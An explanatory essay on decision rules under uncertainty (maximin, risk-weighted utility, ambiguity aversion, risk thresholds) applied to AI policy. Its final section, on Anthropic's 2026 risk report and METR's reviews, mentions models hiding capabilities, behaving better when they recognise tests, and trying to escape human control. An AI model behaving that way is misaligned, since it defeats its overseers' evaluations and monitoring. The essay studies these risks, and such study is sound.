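An invented example shows how these decision rules differ. A government can let AI development continue at full speed, slow it down or stop it. Nobody knows whether advanced AI is easy or hard to make safe. Extinction is worth 0 and a quick success is worth 100.

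| Policy | If AI is easy to make safe | If AI is hard to make safe |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | 100 | 0 |
| Slow down | 90 | 50 |
| Stop | 60 | 60 |

Stopping leaves the world as it is today, which is worth 60. Slowing down delays the benefits if AI is easy to make safe. If it is hard, there are serious accidents, but people have time to learn from them.

At a 10% chance that AI is hard to make safe, the expected values are 90 for continuing, 86 for slowing down and 60 for stopping. Maximising expected value therefore favours continuing, but other decision rules lead to different choices.

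| Rule | How it ranks policies | Choice at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | By their average outcome | Continue |
| Maximin | By their worst outcome | Stop |
| Risk-weighted expected utility | By an average that gives bad outcomes extra weight | Slow down |
| Ambiguity aversion | By their lowest average across a range of probabilities, here 1% to 30% | Slow down |
| Minimax regret | By how far they could fall short of the best choice | Slow down |
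| Limit on tolerable risk | Excludes any policy with too high a chance of extinction | Slow down or stop |

Someone who put the chance of catastrophe above one in six wouldn't need a special rule to justify slowing down, because slowing down would then have the highest expected value. Above three in four, stopping would have the highest expected value. The choice of rule matters most to people who think the danger is real but fairly unlikely.

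### Maximin and the precautionary principle

A person who follows maximin chooses the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. In the example, the worst outcomes are 0, 50 and 60, so they choose to stop. They would make the same choice even if the chance that AI is hard to make safe were one in a billion, because maximin does not use probabilities.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein thinks maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the least bad worst case, is a "terrible idea" for regulation in general, since it would usually leave people worse off. But in *Maximin* (2020), he describes four situations in which the rule is attractive. In the first, the worst case is very bad and reasonably likely. In the second, it is very unlikely but so bad that preventing it is still worth the cost. Expected value reasoning may give the same answer in both of these. In the third, nobody can assign probabilities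 at all, and in the fourth, extreme outcomes are much more probable than usual. Even then, Sunstein hesitates if the precaution is very expensive or would sacrifice very large gains.

The philosopher John Rawls gave the best-known defence of maximin. He defended it for people who have no reliable probabilities, care little about gaining more than the safe option guarantees, and face alternatives that could end in something they could hardly accept. Stephen Gardiner, who applied Rawls's conditions to environmental policy, illustrates them with a choice between an option that brings either $100 or a bullet and one that brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Without knowing the odds, hardly anyone would risk being shot for an extra $50.

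Rawls's condition about gains is the hardest to meet for AI. In the example, stopping gives up 40 points, two-thirds of the value of today's world. Somebody with a disease that AI might cure would care a great deal about that loss. Maximin is more plausible for people who expect AI to make life only slightly better. Gardiner thought that genetically modified crops met the conditions, and the political theorist Jon Elster made a similar case about nuclear power. Both examples now look dated, which is a reason to be careful about applying the rule to a new technology.

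Caution can also end badly. The precautionary principle holds, roughly, that people should guard against serious harm without waiting for proof that it will happen. As Sunstein argues in *The Paralyzing Principle*, anyone who applied this to every risk would be "forbidding every imaginable step, including no step at all." Suppose the example had a third possibility, in which a pandemic will kill everyone unless advanced AI arrives quickly enough to prevent it. Slowing down and stopping would then also have a worst outcome of 0, so maximin could not be used to choose among the three policies.

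Gardiner responds by counting only realistic threats. That would exclude a pandemic with a one in a billion chance, but people would still have to judge probabilities, if only roughly. The restriction also brings back the difficulties of ignoring small probabilities.

### Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility

The philosopher Lara Buchak developed a rule between maximin and expected value. It starts with the worst outcome, which a person is sure to get at least, and adds each possible improvement on it. If the outcomes from worst to best have utilities u₁, u₂, u₃ and so on, the risk-weighted expected utility is

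REU = u₁ + R(chance of at least u₂) × (u₂ − u₁) + R(chance of at least u₃) × (u₃ − u₂) + …

The function R describes the person's attitude to risk. It turns each probability into a weight between 0 and 1. If R(x) = x, the formula gives the ordinary expected utility. If R(x) = x², a 50% chance of an improvement counts for only 25%, so the person is cautious. With R(x) = x², the three policies score as follows:

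- Continue: 0 + 0.9² × 100 = 81
- Slow down: 50 + 0.9² × 40 = 82.4
- Stop: 60

This person slows down. They would continue only if the chance that AI is hard to make safe were below about 9%, compared with 17% for someone who maximises expected value.

Under expected utility theory, people avoid risks because each extra dollar matters less to them than the last. Buchak's theory also allows caution about things that don't lose value this way. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, gives the example of Sheila, a birdwatcher who enjoys every new species as much as the last. She can visit a reserve where she will certainly see 49 new species, or one where she has an even chance of seeing 100 or none. The second has the higher expected value, at 50, but it seems reasonable to choose the first.

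The same reasoning lets a person refuse Cowen's game, which offers a 51% chance of a second Earth and a 49% chance that everything disappears, while still valuing all lives equally. With R(x) = x², the gamble is worth 0.51² × 2 ≈ 0.52 Earths, less than the one Earth we already have. Even a slight aversion to risk is enough, since 51% is close to an even chance. Pascal's mugger is harder to escape because, although squaring a tiny probability makes it much smaller, the mugger can promise a larger reward to make up for it.

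The theory's critics object that it lets irrelevant possibilities change a person's choice. A person with R(x) = x² prefers a certain benefit of 1 to a gamble with a 98% chance of 1, a 1% chance of 10 and a 1% chance of nothing. Both options include a 98% chance of 1. If we replace that shared part with a 98% chance of nothing, the choice is between a 2% chance of 1 and a 1% chance of 10, and the same person prefers the chance of 10. Buchak's defenders reply that the shared part was relevant, because in the first choice it made a benefit certain.

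### When risk aversion favours extinction

Pettigrew shows that this kind of caution can have an alarming result if the future might be worse than extinction. He imagines four futures and measures the value of each in years of extremely happy human life.

| Future | Value | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 |
| Long and mediocre, or shorter and happy | 10¹¹ | about 99% |
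| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1% |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million |

A donor can lower the chance of extinction by 1 in 100,000, which makes each of the other futures slightly more likely. The long happy future is 100 times as probable as the miserable one, so the donation has an expected value of about a billion years of happy life.

Now suppose the donor uses R(x) = x^1.5, a moderate level of caution at which Sheila would accept 35 species for certain instead of an even chance of 100. The weight on the long happy future falls from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 32 million, and the weight on the miserable one rises to 1.5 in 10 million, almost five times as much. Preventing extinction makes both futures more likely, so for this donor the harm outweighs the benefit. By the same calculation, they should prefer a charity that works towards a peaceful end to humanity.

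Pettigrew doesn't recommend this. He expects many readers to see it as a reason to reject the longtermists' way of measuring value or the consequentialist ethics behind it, and he stays neutral about which conclusion to draw. Counting animals or artificial minds wouldn't remove the problem, because they could suffer too.

The result depends on small differences in how cautious the donor is, and nobody knows their own attitude to risk that precisely. With his figures, an exponent below about 1.4 still favours preventing extinction. At 1.5, preventing extinction becomes the better choice again if art, science and other achievements make the long happy future more than 2.5 times as valuable, but at 1.6 even an eightfold increase isn't enough.

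Pettigrew then argues that even people who aren't cautious should choose cautiously for others. He imagines the leader of eight roped climbers, who must decide whether to attempt a dangerous section without consulting the rest. Three of the eight would rather descend. Most readers will agree that the leader should take them down, and Pettigrew concludes that a person who might harm others should give extra weight to those who dislike risk. Buchak had proposed a stricter principle, under which we use the most cautious reasonable attitude to risk unless we know the other person's. Pettigrew thinks this is too strict, since a government can be justified in building nuclear power stations even though some reasonable people consider them too dangerous.

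Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, explain the climbers example differently, suggesting that people find it wrong to expose others to a serious risk of harm without their consent. This also explains why a doctor may carry out a risky operation on a patient who has agreed to it, even without knowing how the patient feels about risk in general. If they are right, the example supports the objection that AI developers are gambling with other people's lives, but not a general rule of caution.

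They also point out that our choices affect which people will exist, and so whose attitudes to risk we should consult. Suppose a parent could either have a child now, who would grow up cautious and whose life might be very happy or very unhappy, or wait and have a different child, who would grow up loving risk and whose life would certainly be satisfactory. Either choice would be wrong judged by the attitude of the resulting child, because the cautious child's attitude to risk favours waiting and the risk-loving child's favours the gamble.

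Their most practical reply is that people who fear a miserable future should work against its causes, such as permanent totalitarianism. If two projects reduce the chance of misery equally, but one leads to happy or mediocre futures and the other to extinction, the first is better whatever a person's attitude to risk. They add that humanity is unlikely to end voluntarily, and that a violent attempt to end it could make a miserable future more likely. This is a convincing reason not to hasten extinction, but cautious longtermists still have to show that preventing extinction doesn't make terrible futures too much more likely.

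### Ambiguity aversion and robust decisions

Buchak's rule still requires a probability for every outcome. Weisbach (2015), in *Introduction*, treats "Knightian uncertainty", "deep uncertainty" and "ambiguity" as names for the same problem, which is that people sometimes have to decide without the information they need for well-formed judgments.

In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg showed that many people dislike bets with unknown probabilities because the probabilities are unknown. Imagine one urn with 50 red and 50 black balls, and another with 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on the first urn than the second, whether they are betting on red or on black. No single credence fits both choices, because red and black would each need less than a 50% chance of being drawn from the second urn, and their chances must add up to 100%.

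A common way to model ambiguity aversion is to calculate an option's expected value for every probability in a range and judge the option by the lowest result. Suppose the chance that AI is hard to make safe is somewhere between 1% and 30%. The lowest expected value is then 70 for continuing, 78 for slowing down and 60 for stopping, so an ambiguity-averse person slows down. They would continue if the range were 1% to 15%, and stop if it were 0% to 100%, because the rule would then be the same as maximin.

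If a person chooses the option whose lowest expected value is highest, the choice depends heavily on the most pessimistic probability they include in their range. Ambiguity aversion doesn't always favour caution about AI. The world has never paused AI development, so the effects of a pause are also uncertain. If slowing down might let a reckless country take the lead, the lowest expected value of slowing down could be worse than that of continuing.

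Analysts at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, developed robust decision-making for problems like this. They use a computer to simulate a proposed policy in thousands of futures, look for the conditions under which it fails, change the policy to deal with them, and run the simulations again. They want a policy that works acceptably across a wide range of futures, even if another would be better in the most likely one.

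One way to compare policies is by regret, which is how far a policy falls short of the best one for the way the world turns out to be. If AI is easy to make safe, stopping falls 40 points short of continuing. If it is hard, continuing falls 60 points short of stopping. Slowing down falls at most 10 points short in either case, so its worst-case regret is the smallest of the three.

Another rule is to accept any option whose expected value meets a set minimum. With a minimum of 75, continuing is acceptable if the chance that AI is hard to make safe is at most 25%, slowing down is acceptable up to 37.5%, and stopping is never acceptable. With a minimum of 55, stopping is always acceptable, and slowing down is acceptable up to 87.5%. People using this rule must still decide for themselves what minimum they would tolerate, and they must do so openly.

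Its most useful idea for AI is to choose policies that people can change later. A government could slow development now and agree in advance what evidence would make it stop or speed up. This works only if the evidence arrives before the catastrophe. It offers little protection if the first clear sign that a system is dangerous is that nobody can control it.

### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Sometimes the expected value doesn't exist. In his work on climate change, the economist Martin Weitzman published a result about this in 2009, which he called the dismal theorem.

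Suppose the harm from a disaster is 10 if it leaves people with a tenth of what they now consume, 100 if it leaves them with a hundredth, and so on. Suppose also that these disasters have probabilities of 1%, 0.1%, 0.01% and so on. The expected harm is

1% × 10 + 0.1% × 100 + 0.01% × 1,000 + … = 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1 + …,

which has no limit. Any measure that made all these disasters slightly less likely would be worth any price, and cost-benefit analysis could no longer compare one such measure with another. If each disaster were instead a hundredth as likely as the one before, the sum would be 0.1 + 0.01 + 0.001 + …, or about 0.11.

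Weitzman argued that the dangerous pattern arises naturally when people have little data. If they knew how widely outcomes vary, they could treat extreme ones as vanishingly improbable. But they have to estimate the variation from limited experience, so they can't rule out that it is much greater than it appears. As a result, the probabilities they assign fall only slowly as outcomes become more extreme, which statisticians call a fat tail.

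The main criticism, from the economist William Nordhaus, is that the theorem also assumes, implausibly, that harm grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. People would then pay any amount to avoid the tiniest chance of losing everything, which they plainly don't do. Chevalier estimates, for example, that the United States has spent at most $3 billion on defence against asteroids. If there is a limit to how bad a disaster can be, the expected harm is finite.

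But the calculation is still unreliable with a limit on how bad an outcome can be. Raising the limit in the example from 1,000 to a million raises the expected harm from about 0.3 to about 0.6, which could double the right amount to spend. Where to set the limit is a value judgment that no data can settle.

The theorem has less force for AI calculations that count only people alive today. At the usual value of a statistical life, the death of every American would cost about $3,400 trillion, so a 10% risk of it has a finite expected cost of about $340 trillion. The theorem becomes relevant when people treat extinction as infinitely bad or consider ever larger futures without limit.

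### Limits on tolerable risk

Regulators of dangerous industries often avoid these problems by setting a fixed limit. In aviation, any failure that would prevent a plane from flying and landing safely must happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Regulators derived this figure from accident records, which showed about one serious accident per million flight hours. Technical systems caused roughly a tenth of these, or about one per ten million hours. Regulators assumed that a plane has about 100 possible failures of this kind and divided that rate equally among them.

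Britain's Health and Safety Executive treats a risk to a member of the public as intolerable if the chance of death is above 1 in 10,000 per year, and as broadly acceptable if it is below about 1 in a million. Between these limits, the operator has to keep reducing the risk until further reductions would cost far more than they are worth. The Executive developed the limits for nuclear power stations and later applied them to other industries.

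The table applies the 1 in 10,000 limit to estimates of extinction from AI, spreading each risk evenly over its period.

| Estimate | Average risk per year | Compared with the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Hubinger, 10% within a decade | 1 in 95 | About 105 times as high |
| AI experts in the 2022 tournament, 3% by 2100 | 1 in 2,600 | About 4 times as high |
| Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament, 0.38% by 2100 | 1 in 20,500 | About half |

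Even the superforecasters' estimate is about 50 times the limit for a "broadly acceptable" risk, so the British rules would still require developers to reduce the risk wherever they reasonably could.

These limits protect individuals, and regulators are stricter about accidents that kill many people at once. The British regulator considers an accident that kills 50 people intolerable if its probability is above 1 in 5,000 a year. For the same expected number of deaths, the limit for killing 8.3 billion people would be 1 in 830 billion a year. That is far below Chevalier's estimate of the risk from asteroids, and no developer could show that it met such a limit.

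A fixed limit on risk ignores how much good a technology would do. A limit of 1 in 10,000 forbids a cure for every disease if the risk is 1 in 9,000, but allows a trivial product if the risk is 1 in 11,000. People who haven't agreed to the risk may still find the limit reassuring, because a developer can't justify a higher chance of killing them by predicting enormous benefits for everyone else.

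Regulators also have to decide whether the limit applies to each system or to all of them together. American nuclear regulators use a benchmark of a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of serious damage to a reactor's core. If 400 reactors were exactly at that level, there would be one such accident every 25 years on average. A limit for each AI model would similarly allow the total risk to rise with every new release.

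The largest obstacle for AI is the lack of evidence. An aircraft engineer can measure how often a part fails and add a backup. If two independent parts each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. Nobody can measure how often an AI system will try to take power, and copies of the same model are likely to fail together.

For this reason, Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung recommended a compromise in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024). AI companies would first decide how much risk is too much, then use that decision to set capability thresholds, such as a limit on how much a model may help someone build a biological weapon. They would base most decisions on the capability thresholds, which are easier to test.

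### METR's review of a judgment of low risk

Anthropic already publishes risk assessments that rely on evidence about particular models instead of a p(doom). According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026), the company's August 2026 report covers the dangers of misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, AI that automates research, and chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment "low", up from "very low" in February.

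Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases its misalignment rating on eight claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong capabilities they can hide. Another is that a model is very unlikely to be severely misaligned throughout its behaviour without anyone having noticed. The company supports this with its experience of earlier models, its deliberate attempts to train misaligned ones, and its tests of the current ones. Other claims concern how likely its monitoring and security are to prevent a disaster if a model is misaligned.

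Like Carlsmith's premises, the claims let a critic say exactly where the argument fails. They are also much closer to what people can test. If models recognise tests and behave better during them, the claim about unnoticed misalignment becomes weaker. Anthropic lists this possibility among the limitations of its assessment.

In October, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models and their risks, published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its models in July was low, though only as a best guess. Their main reason was that the models weren't capable enough, and they gave much less credit to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that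 Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

That last doubt greatly weakens the report as evidence. Suppose the company's methods would produce a rating of "low" 95% of the time if the risk were low and 60% of the time if it were high. A reader who began with a 20% credence that the risk was high should lower it only to about 14% after reading the report.

The review also had limits. Jurkovic and colleagues call it "relatively lightweight" and based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. That version included examples missing from the public one, which led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions.

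METR has also disagreed with Anthropic. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), which covers the February report, METR found that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. Anthropic shared extensive private data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. In that review, METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. So experts can be unsure whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, even though such thresholds are supposed to be easier to check than probabilities.

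Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that outsiders can properly audit such assessments yet, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control. Companies report results on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has only taught the models to do well on those tests. A regulator applying a limit of 1 in 10,000 a year would have no accepted way to turn this evidence into a probability.

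This kind of argument also applies only to the models it covers. Jurkovic and colleagues agreed with the rating mainly because of what the July models couldn't do, so their agreement offers little reassurance about more capable models.
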